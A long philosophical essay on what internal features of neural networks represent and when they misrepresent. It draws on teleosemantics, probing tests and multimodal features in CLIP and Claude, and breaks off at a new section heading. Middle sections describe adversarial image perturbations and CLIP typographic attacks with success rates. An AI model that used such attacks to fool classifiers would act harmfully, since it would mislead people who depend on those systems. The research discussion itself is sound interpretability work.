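On Karen Neander's theory, a sensory state represents what the system that produces it was selected for responding to. A frog's eyes and visual pathways can't detect nutrition, and a system can't be selected for a sensitivity it never had. So the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, and a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't made a perceptual mistake. The theory still allows for mistakes. A frog with a damaged thalamus makes one when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand, which is not small.

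But the visual system responds even more directly to light patterns on the retina. To exclude them, Neander adds that the system was selected for responding to the light *as a means* of responding to the object, not the other way round. Bergman cites several philosophers who think this addition fails.

Paul Pietroski's example of the kimus, a kind of imaginary creature, shows how much these theories differ. A mutation gives the kimus an internal state that red things cause, and they enjoy being in it. They climb a hill every morning to look at something red, such as the rising sun, and so avoid the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the state represents that there are fewer snorfs this way, and on Neander's it represents red. Pietroski notes that the kimus would eagerly join the snorfs if we planted a red flag among them.

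For the cat feature, Neander's approach suggests a content like "cat-shaped thing", because the earlier layers can respond only to what is visible in the image. Millikan's suggests whatever had to be present for the later layers to do their job, which may well be a cat. Each theory can pick out one candidate, but neither gives a reason for its choice that the other side would accept. Neander can argue that contents like hers fit scientific explanations of vision, which start with surface properties. Millikan can argue that creatures need to represent properties they can't directly detect, such as whether something is nutritious.

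### Letting one property explain the others

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga adds a step to Millikan's theory to try to derive the content "fly". Millikan's appeal to the consumer excludes causes closer to the frog's internal state, such as light on the retina, but leaves several properties of the prey. The fly was small, nutritious and not poisonous, and these properties all help explain why catching it was good for the frog. Artiga selects the property that best explains why the others occur together.

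The paper's main example is a dragonfly that eats mosquitoes. Being a mosquito helps explain why something is small, has wings and is nutritious, whereas its size doesn't explain why it has wings or is nutritious. Being a mosquito explains clearly more of the other properties than any rival does, which makes "mosquito" the content. By the same reasoning, the state that makes a toad snap at small dark things represents "fly", so the toad is making a mistake when it responds to a pellet.

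This proposal is attractive, but it doesn't pick out a single content for real dragonflies, which also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. No single kind of insect explains why the whole set of properties occurs together, so the state represents "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper" and so on. Artiga accepts this and suggests that "bug" would be approximately right. The proposal therefore avoids disjunctive content only when the animal's diet is sufficiently uniform.

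Artiga's rule favours "cat" over "cat-shaped thing", since being a cat explains the pointed ears, the whiskers and the short muzzle. But if firing on foxes was useful too, the rule may favour "cat or fox". Artiga dismisses "mosquito or pellet" partly because no pellets were present in the circumstances that gave the state its function. We can't dismiss "cat or fox" this way if foxes were in the training data.

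### Explaining success at a task

Shea's theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) is the easiest to apply to networks. Shea begins with the tasks that a system performs and asks what its internal states must represent to explain its success. An outcome is one of these tasks, or "task functions", if the system produces it robustly (from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions) and some process has stabilised it. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the system's survival can stabilise an outcome. Deliberate design can also give a system a task.

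Shea illustrates this with a machine that moves along a line to a charging point. To add some numbers, suppose that the charger is at position 10 and the machine starts at 4. An internal register $r$ tracks the machine's position, and the machine computes

$$\delta = t - r,$$

where $t$ is 10. It starts with $\delta = 6$ and moves until $\delta = 0$. Reaching the charger is a robust outcome, because the machine gets there from many starting points, and a stabilised one, because the machine would have stopped running if it hadn't recharged. We can explain its success by saying that $r$ represents its position and $\delta$ represents its distance from the charger. If a fault makes $r$ read 3 too high, the machine stops at 7, and we can explain its failure by saying that $r$ misrepresented where it was.

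A machine that assembled itself by accident a moment ago could move in exactly the same way, but nothing would make stopping at 10 a success and stopping at 7 a failure until the machine had recharged at 10 a few times. This is why Shea thinks history matters, though it needn't be long.

Suppose a network's task is to sort photographs by the animal in them. The cat feature's correlation with cats explains how the network succeeds, and its firings on foxes help explain the network's errors, so the feature represents cats. If the task is to spot animals that might raid a bird's nest, the correlation with cat-or-fox may explain success better. The same pattern of firing can have a narrow content in one network and a disjunctive one in another. Fodor thought a theory of content should allow this. Shea expects disjunctive contents to be uncommon in simple systems because an arbitrary disjunction,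 such as "cat or Tuesday", rarely gives a good causal explanation.

In a system with many parts, the contents of the parts also have to fit together. In one of Shea's examples, a brain area helps to judge the colour of a display of dots. One state might represent that most of the dots are red, or that most of the coloured area is red. Another might represent that the reward depends on the number of dots, or that it depends on the area. We can interpret both states in terms of dots or both in terms of area, but mixing the two explains the choice poorly. This rules out the mixed interpretations but leaves both consistent ones.

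In the frog's case, Shea agrees with Millikan that success matters more than what the eye can detect. But he finds no reason to expect such a simple system to distinguish "flying insect" from "flying nutritious object", and accepts that its content may be indeterminate between them. In a later reply, Shea reports Frances Egan's objection that his theory has a pragmatic element he doesn't recognise. If the choice of task depends on what we want to explain, the content does too, and two researchers with different interests could reach different answers about the same feature.

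### What did training select for?

Theories of function were made for animals and people, but each part of the frog's story has a rough counterpart in a network:

| Role in the theory | Frog | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Past experience that gave the state its function | encounters with prey | training data |
| Selector | survival and reproduction | the loss |
| Producer | visual system | earlier layers |
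| Consumer | prey-catching system | later layers |

The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Evolution selects among rival individuals, whereas training usually changes a single network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Justin Garson's proposal that a process counts as selection if it keeps some things and not others, even if nothing reproduces. On this broader view, or on Shea's view of learning, training can give features functions.

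It is difficult to say *which* functions. Suppose people label a collection of photographs and give 1,000 of them the label "cat". Of these, 980 show cats and 20 show foxes. They also label another 10 photographs of cats "dog" by accident. The outputs of a network that detected cats perfectly would differ from the labels on 30 photographs, while those of a network that perfectly predicted which photographs the labellers call "cat" would match every label. The loss compares outputs with labels, so it would be lower for the second network. With flawless labels, the two networks would have the same loss on every photograph in the collection, and training would give us no reason to prefer either description.

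Shea's example of a child learning to clap makes this worry more pressing. The child learns to clap because its parent smiles, and Shea concludes that the clapping has the function of making the parent smile. By the same reasoning, the function of the network's output might be to match the label. The cat feature would then represent that the labellers would call this a cat, and it would be accurate when it fired on a fox they had mislabelled as a cat.

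Neander could reply that the feature responds to pixels and never to the photograph's label, though this leads back to "cat-shaped thing". Artiga's rule seems to do better. The cat in a photograph explains both the label and the whiskers, but the label doesn't explain the whiskers. The rule works here only if being a cat is among the properties that explain why training succeeded. Someone could object that each change to the parameters depends on the pixels and the label, whatever was in front of the camera. I think this objection leaves out why those pixels and labels go together, which is that there were cats in front of the camera.

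Another option is to say that detecting cats is the network's task because the engineers wanted a cat detector. Fodor would object, as he did to relying on a teacher's intentions, that this explains the feature's content by the content of someone's intentions. That objection matters if we want to know where all content comes from, but it matters less if we just want to know what a particular feature represents. This option also implies, oddly, that two teams with different intentions could train identical networks on identical data and end up with features that represent different things. And a language model is usually trained to predict the next piece of text, so its engineers may have had no intentions about cats.

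It is also unclear what the later layers need from the feature. Suppose it has a value of 5 for a cat and 3 for a fox, and a separate fox feature has values of 0 and 4. A later component that subtracts the second from the first gets 5 for the cat and −1 for the fox, so the network labels both correctly. Firing on foxes then does no harm, and "cat-shaped animal" explains the feature's role better than "cat" does. But another component might use the cat feature without the subtraction and work properly only when there is a cat. The frog's state has one obvious consumer, while a feature in the middle of a network may have hundreds. Papineau once argued that content is often indeterminate outside systems of belief and desire, because several systems could equally well count as the consumer. Shea's theory doesn't require us to choose a consumer, but we still have to decide which tasks the feature's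 content should explain.

Developers also often train a network on one collection and then continue training it on another, which is called fine-tuning. Suppose they train it to name animals and then fine-tune it to warn about anything that might eat nesting birds. The feature's firing on foxes, a mistake in the first task, is now useful. Many philosophers hold that functions depend on recent selection, since a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, though its ancestors' wings did. On that view the feature should eventually represent cat-or-fox, but the theory doesn't determine how many steps of fine-tuning this would take.

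## When a feature fires on the wrong thing, is it making a mistake?

When the cat feature fires on a fox, we can say that it represents cats and has misfired, or that it represents cats or foxes and has fired correctly. Both descriptions fit the activations, so we need some other reason to prefer one. It helps to look at cases where a network seems to go badly wrong and researchers know a lot about why.

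Adversarial images are images altered or created to fool a network. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes the best-known one. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for people to notice, and a classifier then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

### How a small change adds up

A simple classifier might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, add up the results, and label the image "gibbon" if the total is high enough. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the total by only 0.001. But someone who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower the others by the same amount, which raises the total by 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.1. Real networks are more complicated, but small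 changes can build up through their layers in a similar way.

Many researchers assumed that networks were vulnerable because they had learned accidental quirks of their training images. If they were right, it would be natural to call the panda case a plain error, since the network would be responding to something unrelated to gibbons.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the patterns in these perturbations are useful for recognising ordinary images. Their experiment had four steps:

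1. Take a photograph of, say, a dog, and choose a target label, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier answers "cat".
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on these altered photographs alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

In one version they chose the target labels at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that every dog might get the label "cat" and every cat the label "deer". They ran both experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and on a restricted version of the larger ImageNet.

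| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, target labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is the most striking, because a classifier that learned from what people can see would have called dogs "cats" and done worse than guessing. The new classifiers must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps identify real cats.

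Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns "non-robust features", using "feature" for something measurable in the image and not for a component of the network. Let $y$ be 1 for a cat and −1 for anything else, and let $f(x)$ measure how strongly a pattern is present in image $x$, relative to its average. The pattern is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0,$$

which means that it tends to be stronger in images of cats. It is robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst small change $\delta$ to every image:

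$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

A non-robust pattern is useful but fails this second condition. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust patterns, because relying on any useful pattern reduces the loss. For example, a faint texture that people can't see is as useful in training as a pair of ears if it predicts the label equally well.

### Detecting a pattern and being wrong about a cat

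Suppose the cat feature fires on an altered photograph of a dog. This is an error if the feature represents cats, but not if it represents "cat, or anything with this faint pattern", because the photograph does contain the pattern. The experiment makes the broader content more credible than it would be if the pattern were noise.

However, a pattern can be good evidence of a cat without being part of what the feature represents. Spots are a good sign of measles, but a doctor who diagnoses measles from painted-on spots is still wrong, even though she saw the spots correctly. Similarly, an early feature in a network could correctly detect the faint pattern while a later one wrongly represents a cat. So the result of Ilyas and colleagues undermines the explanation that the network erred by responding to noise, but it doesn't show that the network made no error.

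The broader content seems less natural to us than "cat". Buckner compares this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", which applies to things that are green before some future time or blue after it. Every emerald so far has been both green and grue, yet we expect future emeralds to be green. Quine's explanation was that evolution made us notice the similarities that were useful to our ancestors. A network doesn't share that history, so what seems natural to us is weak evidence about what its features represent. Some birds see colour contrasts in plumage that most people can't, and we still accept that the contrasts are real.

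Buckner allows that a pattern useful for prediction may be an *artefact*, introduced by the method of processing, rather than a real property of cats. We can use a lens flare to work out where the light is in a photograph, though there was no flare in the scene. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably brought on a visual migraine. The jagged shapes Buckner saw were a reliable sign of being in that forest, but they weren't part of it. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on what we want it for, since a film director may add lens flares on purpose.

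Buckner goes further and suggests that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial image "really" depicts. This is plausible for patterns that a computer generates from scratch, but less so for the altered panda, since there was a panda in front of the camera. The photograph doesn't show a gibbon, but it is harder to say whether the network's internal features represent what a photograph shows. Buckner cites a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels networks had given to many nonsense images. Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is. In that case, a feature might represent "looks like a gibbon", and for some nonsense images that would be accurate.

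### Has the result held up?

Several research groups responded to Ilyas and colleagues in the online journal *Distill*. On Buckner's reading, even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended the findings. But Ilyas and colleagues report Gabriel Goh's finding that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version could come from robust patterns that leaked into the altered images. They also report that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images from which a new network couldn't learn to classify ordinary images. So only some adversarial images contain useful patterns, and it is harder to describe a network's response to the others as correct detection.

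Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different mechanism. In superposition the directions of different features overlap, so activity in one adds a little to the others. If $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $\vec{f}_i$ is its direction, the cat feature receives an extra

$$\sum_i a_i \langle \vec{f}_i, \vec{f}_{\text{cat}} \rangle.$$

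Suppose 50 other features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the cat direction. If an ordinary image activates three of them at 0.2, the cat feature gets an extra 0.06, which the network can cancel with a small negative constant. If an attacker activates all 50 at 0.2, the cat feature gets an extra 1, which may be enough to make it fire.

In small artificial models that had to store 100 features in 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made models more vulnerable, and that adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples to the training data, reduced superposition. They couldn't change superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they showed that SAEs reconstruct the activations of more robust versions better, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

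This mechanism gives us a better reason to speak of error. If training gave the network a negative constant *in order to* cancel stray activity, then training worked against the firings that stray activity causes. But Gorton and Lewis also think that perturbations contain mixtures of signals from useful circuits. They would explain the result of Ilyas and colleagues this way, though their experiments don't test that explanation.

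The general link between superposition and vulnerability is also in doubt. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can make networks more robust while increasing the number of features they effectively use. The number tended to rise when the task was easy and the network had capacity to spare, and to fall when the task was harder or the network was smaller. Both findings could be right, since ImageNet is a hard task for a network as small as ResNet18. But superposition probably isn't the whole explanation, and we can't assume that a given adversarial firing is just interference.

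### Snow, wolves and three standards of error

Networks can also go wrong on ordinary photographs. Researchers use the term *shortcut learning* for cases where a network relies on an easy clue that happened to go with the right answer in training. Suppose a network learns to distinguish wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf is in snow and every husky is on grass. The network develops a feature that fires on snow and makes the answer "wolf" more likely. When it is then shown a husky in snow, it answers "wolf".

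The designers wanted the network to identify wolves, so its answer is an error by the standard of their intentions. But they had no intentions about this feature, and probably didn't know it existed. Wanting the whole network to detect wolves doesn't seem to imply that every part of it should. The parts of an eye help an animal find food, but that doesn't mean each of them represents food.

The training signal is a less obvious standard. As with cats and the label "cat", the loss can't separate wolves from snow if the two always go together in training. If we appeal to the label people *would* have given a husky in snow, our standard is no longer the signal that shaped the network. The standard can also change with the method of training, so the same kind of firing could count as correct in one network and as an error in another. Ordinary training rewards a network for using a faint but predictive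 pattern, whereas adversarial training penalises it when an attacker can exploit that pattern.

Finally, we can look at how later layers use the feature. If its only effect is to make "wolf" more likely, we might say that the later layers treat it as a sign of a wolf, and that it was wrong about the husky. But we could equally say that the feature represents snow and that the error is in how the later layers use it. Evidence of other uses would help us decide. If the feature also helps the network write captions such as "a dog in the snow" and estimate the temperature, "snow" explains all three uses, while "wolf" explains only one. The feature would then be accurate, and the mistake would be in the step from snow to wolf.

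How the network uses an internal feature seems the best of these standards for judging whether the feature is mistaken, because it is the only one that depends on what that particular feature does. The designers' intentions are a better guide to whether the network's final answer is wrong.

### Harding's test for misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes use one of three conditions on representation in language models. The other two, as mentioned earlier, are carrying information about the property and being able to misrepresent it. Each condition has its own test:

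- **Information.** Researchers train a probe to predict the property from the activations and check it on new inputs.
- **Use.** Researchers change the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, and see whether the output gets worse in the way they would expect.
- **Misrepresentation.** Researchers change the activations so that probes move closer to the truth, and see whether the output improves.

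The information condition allows for error, because activations can be informative about a property across many inputs and still misrepresent it for one of them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that misrepresentation would be impossible if every representation had to carry information in Dretske's stricter sense.

Harding's example is the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room." Suppose that the language model BERT judges it ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that a probe's probability for "noun" rises from, say, 0.1 to 0.8. Harding measures the distance from the truth with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in this case is

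$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = -\ln(\text{probability of ``noun''}),$$

and it falls from about 2.30 to 0.22. If BERT now gives a higher probability to "grammatical", this supports the researcher's explanation.

The change should shift the outputs of all plausible, successful probes for the property in the right direction, because we don't know exactly how later layers read the activations. It should also leave the outputs of probes for other properties roughly as they were, since otherwise the network's output might improve for an unrelated reason. Harding accepts that experiments can only approximate these ideals.

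### Does the test assume its answer?

To correct the activations, a researcher must first choose a property and say what its true value is. Consider what happens when we test the husky in snow for two different properties:

| Property tested | True value | What probes read | Effect of the correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | no | yes | the answer changes to "husky" | misrepresentation |
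| Snow | yes | yes | there is nothing to correct | no misrepresentation |

Both results can be right, but even from both together we can't determine whether the feature represents wolves or snow. In the test, we assume a candidate content and check whether, on that assumption, an error explains the bad answer.

That doesn't make the test circular, because the candidate can still fail. The network described earlier labels foxes correctly because a later component subtracts a fox feature from the cat feature. Setting the cat feature to zero for a fox would do little to improve an answer that was already right, so the test would give us no reason to say the feature misrepresents the fox as a cat.

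The test also assumes a task, because the researcher has to decide what counts as a better output. Correcting "cat" on a fox may help a network that names animals but harm one that warns about nest raiders. Harding stipulates the task to avoid having to settle where meaning ultimately comes from. Yetman objects that this makes representation too narrow, because a map of Toronto helps explain how someone finds their way between any two places in the city, not just on one trip. Yetman's objection is a good reason to test the snow feature on captions and temperatures as well as on wolves.

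Even then, theories of content differ on which failures are misrepresentations. Harding notes that theories like Neander's usually don't count a state as misrepresenting when the system works normally and only the environment is unfavorable. A husky in snow could be such a case.

The requirement to leave other properties alone is the most promising way to separate "wolf" from "snow". If we can lower the probes' estimate of "wolf" without changing their estimate of "snow", and the answer improves, then the activations contain something about wolves that isn't just about snow. If every change that affects one estimate affects the other equally, the test can't separate them. Harding suggests that in some such cases it may be indeterminate which property the activations represent, though the probes may instead be too crude to find a difference that exists.

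## Cats, pictures of cats or the word "cat": what do features that respond to all three represent?

The hypothetical cat feature fires on photographs, drawings and the word "cat". Researchers have found many real features that respond to the same subject in several formats. Such features seem to help with the distality problem. A photograph of a cat has no pixels in common with a Greek sentence about cats, so a feature that responds to both can't simply represent one arrangement of pixels.

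### Spider-Man in a vision model

In 2005 neuroscientists described human neurons that responded to particular people. One fired for photographs of the actor Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found similar neurons in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. These neurons are in the image network, so they respond to a word only when it appears in a picture.

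The best-known neuron of this kind is neuron 244, which fires for photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a neuron for human faces in the older vision model Inception v1 barely responds to drawings or text.

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from one late layer and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a margin of error of about 12 points. A neuron can be interpretable without responding across formats, so this figure doesn't measure how many do. They also found that CLIP recognised some French, German and Indonesian words, but they found no case where it connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

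Most of these neurons also fire, more weakly, for things associated with their main subject. A Barack Obama neuron fires for Michelle Obama, and a "morning" neuron fires for pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images by hand for a Donald Trump neuron. Over 90% of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump, but the neuron also responded to Trump's colleagues, such as Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues therefore compare such neurons to detectors for a topic.

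If neuron 244 represents Spider-Man, its response to any real spider is an error, and if it represents spiders, its response to any costume is an error. If it represents a topic that includes both, neither response is an error.

### The Golden Gate Bridge in seven languages

Some features of language models respond across formats too. To check the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score how well the text fitted the label for roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations. The texts that activated it strongly all fitted well. They also tested the feature on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every language, it was more active on average than any other feature in the dictionary. It also fired on photographs of the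 bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on activations from text.

The feature also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the high scores, because weak activations can greatly outnumber strong ones. Suppose that a feature fires strongly 100 times, always on the bridge, and weakly 900 times, of which 100 are on the bridge. Then the label is right for all the strong firings but for only 20% of firings overall.

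Whether the weak firings are mistakes depends on what the strength of a firing means, and Templeton and colleagues mention several possibilities. If strength measures confidence that the text is about the bridge, a weak firing on Alcatraz is like a forecast of a 10% chance of rain on a day that stays dry, which is hardly an error. If strength measures how closely the text is related to the bridge, the weak firing is accurate. The weak firing may also be interference from overlapping features, or a fault in the SAE. They had more difficulty measuring how often the feature *fails* to fire on text about the bridge, and the Wikipedia sentences are only a basic check.

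### One concept, several languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features that seemed to perform the steps common to the three languages, and 20 of these were active for all three prompts. But only 10 of the 27 influenced the answer enough to remain in the simplified diagrams for all three, so the computation varied more between languages than the set of active features did.

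A broader test used paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations. If $A$ is the set of features that fire anywhere in the English version and $B$ is the set for the French, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

For example, if each version activates 100 features and they share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43. Some features fire on almost any text, so Lindsey and colleagues compared the result with the overlap for unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while many in the middle were shared. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets.

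A model doesn't need English words to connect other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that models also develop shared features when their training data has no English or no dominant language. Claude may still use English words for this, translating other languages into English on the way in. There is some evidence that it does. The shared features for "large" often have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its translations, and Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output.

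### Eyes made of code

Text can also depict things. ASCII art makes pictures from characters such as @ and /, and SVG is code for drawing shapes. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) gave Claude models faces in both formats, with all comments and descriptions removed. One feature fired on the eyes in the ASCII face, on the code for the eyes in the SVG face, and on prose about eyes in several languages. They call these results preliminary, and they examined only a handful of drawings and did not measure how often this happens.

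The eye feature's response to an @ depends heavily on context. An @ alone doesn't activate the feature, but an @ that follows a few characters suggesting the top of a head does. When Tarng and colleagues moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the activation disappeared. These results count against the idea that the feature represents the symbol @ or a small circle.

In one test, researchers used a drawing, written in code, of a dog with a red collar. When they moved the code for the mouth away from the code for the eyes, a "mouth" feature fired most strongly on the collar. This firing is an error if the feature represents mouths, but not if it represents mouth-shaped things near a pair of eyes. It may also be accurate as an estimate. Claude processes the code in order, and by the time it reached the collar it had seen eyes but no obvious mouth, so a rounded red shape was a reasonable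 candidate.

Some of these features seem to represent what comes next rather than what is already there. A "say smile" feature fires just before the smile in the ASCII face, in places where the word "smile" might follow in ordinary text. A feature can therefore be active across formats because the model is about to produce something, so we shouldn't assume that all such features are detectors.

### Do pictures and words share a direction?

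Since the Golden Gate Bridge feature came from text alone, its response to photographs is good evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet itself connected text about the bridge with pictures of it. Newer methods often build in this kind of connection. *SAVERA* (2026), for example, trains a shared encoder to align the features of images and captions. If a latent in that encoder responds to both pictures of cats and the word "cat", the training method may have created the connection. *SAVERA* also cites an experiment by Pach and colleagues in which changing a vision network's features changed what a language model wrote. This shows that the language model uses those features, but not that it has the same features for text.

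A model might instead have one direction for pictures of cats and another for the word, the possibility named in the title of *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026). No single feature would then respond to all three, and some of the puzzle would disappear.

Behaviour gives only weak evidence about which interpretation is right. The 2026 benchmark *ASCIIEval* tested tens of models on ASCII art, presented as text or as an image, and the best models recognised more than 70% of the drawings in some categories. None of them benefited from receiving both formats at once. If the two formats led to separate, partly reliable guesses, a model that combined them well should have improved. But both formats contain the same drawing, so there may have been little to gain.

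### The argument from many routes

We can see a dog, hear it bark or smell it. If all three can produce the same brain state, no retinal image or vibration of the eardrum is present every time that state occurs. The dog is common to all three routes, so it seems natural to say that the state represents dogs. By the same argument, the Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to represent the bridge, since the photographs, English prose and Greek prose that activate it share no pixels or tokens that could be its content.

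Dretske's discussion of the bacteria suggested that responding to cats by several routes isn't enough for a feature to represent cats, because we can join all the input patterns with "or". We can describe the feature as firing for this arrangement of pixels, or that one, or a certain sequence of Greek letters, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about why a state should represent dogs rather than "some complex function of all the diverse causal intermediaries". Dretske's answer, an open-ended ability to learn new signs, is hard to apply to a network whose training has ended.

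A better reply is that the disjunction explains why the feature fired on a particular occasion, but not why training produced one feature that responds to all these patterns. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, suggest an explanation. A model encounters many descriptions of the same bridge, such as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", and it predicts the text that follows better if it treats them as descriptions of one thing.

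The disjunction is also useless for predicting which new inputs will activate the feature. A list of the English phrases that activate it doesn't tell us whether Greek text or photographs will. If the feature represents the bridge, we would expect it to respond to both, and it did. I think this is a good reason to reject the disjunction, at least if a feature's content is supposed to help explain what the network does.

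But rejecting it doesn't get us all the way to the bridge. When we see and hear a dog, the dog causes both the light and the sound. A photograph of a cat also starts with a cat, but the word "cat" starts with somebody typing it, perhaps with no cat for miles around. Photographs and words are connected because English speakers use that word for cats, so the cat isn't a shared cause in the way that the dog is. We could go further back and say that people have the word only because there are cats. That won't work for Spider-Man, who has never caused anything because he doesn't exist. (The Stanford Encyclopedia lists words for things that don't exist among the general objections to causal theories.)

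Such a feature could also represent the topic of cats, which can explain the grouping just as well. Photographs of cats, drawings of cats and the word "cat" tend to appear with similar captions and similar text, which is enough for training to group them. In CLIP, a topic is often the better explanation, because it also explains why a neuron for the colour yellow responds to the word "banana". If the neuron represents only the colour, that response has to be a mistake or a side effect.

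Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond both to code with security flaws and to general discussion of security flaws. These features respond to instances of a flaw as well as mentions of one. A developer who sees such a feature fire can't tell from that alone whether the model is processing insecure code or text about it.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP is a test case for the difference between a thing and its name. The Decoder reported that CLIP identified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod. Goh and colleagues got the same effect by printing "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat. CLIP then gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

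They then added text to 1,000 ordinary photographs, changing about 7 to 8% of the pixels, and counted how often a simple classifier built on CLIP's features gave the answer they wanted. These are the success rates in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*:

| Text added | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 62.2% |
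| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The last two texts don't name the intended answers. "Meow" is the sound a cat makes, and OpenAI traced the piggy-bank answer to a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. So at least some of the effect comes from association, as we would expect if the neurons represent topics.

The iPod example is less direct, because Goh and colleagues found it by trying out class names and don't report an iPod neuron. But even if there is one that fires equally on the device and the label, a wrong answer doesn't show that the neuron is wrong, as with the snow feature. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and a picture with "iPod" written on it probably often had a caption about iPods. If the neuron represents "something to do with iPods", its response to the label is correct. Similarly, a library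 can file a photograph of an iPod and an article about the name under the same subject heading without misfiling either.

So one feature can cover a thing and its name without distinguishing them. The network as a whole might still distinguish them, if later layers combine the feature with something else. Suppose that the iPod feature has value $f$ and another feature, for writing in the picture, has value $w$. One later component computes $f - w$ and answers "there is an iPod" if the result is positive. Another computes $f + w - 6$ and answers "the writing says *iPod*" if that is positive. With some invented values:

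| Picture | $f$ | $w$ | $f - w$ | $f + w - 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPod, no writing | 5 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Apple labelled "iPod" | 5 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Apple labelled "pear" | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| iPod with its name on it | 5 | 6 | −1 | 5 |

This network gets the first three pictures right, although the iPod feature has the same value for the device and the label. It gets the last one wrong because its output identifies the writing but not the device. To get all four right, it would need a record of where each thing is in the picture, or a separate feature for the look of the device.

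Goh and colleagues found a few neurons in CLIP's late layers that respond to strings of letters, such as words ending in "-ing", so some information about writing is available there. Their classifier evidently didn't use it well enough to discount a written label. But mistakes of this kind don't prove that a system can't tell a thing from its name. People are slower and less accurate at naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green, yet they know that the word isn't the colour. A fairer test would have separate questions about the object and the writing, and would include pictures where the two agree as well as pictures where they conflict.

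Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use separate features for concepts and languages. The same features for "large" are active whichever language the prompt is in, while other features indicate the language, and later layers combine the two to produce "large", "grand" or the Chinese word. Lindsey and colleagues could change the language of the answer by replacing the language features. The shared features therefore don't show that Claude can't distinguish French from Chinese, and it would also be a mistake to give them the content "the French word for *large*".

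If researchers found the same arrangement for things and their names, they would have good reason to say that the shared feature represents the topic and that later components represent the iPod or the word. If every later layer instead processed the apple's label exactly as it processed the device, nothing in the network's own processing would justify saying that the feature represents the device and is wrong about the label.

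## Can a model trained only on text have features about the world?

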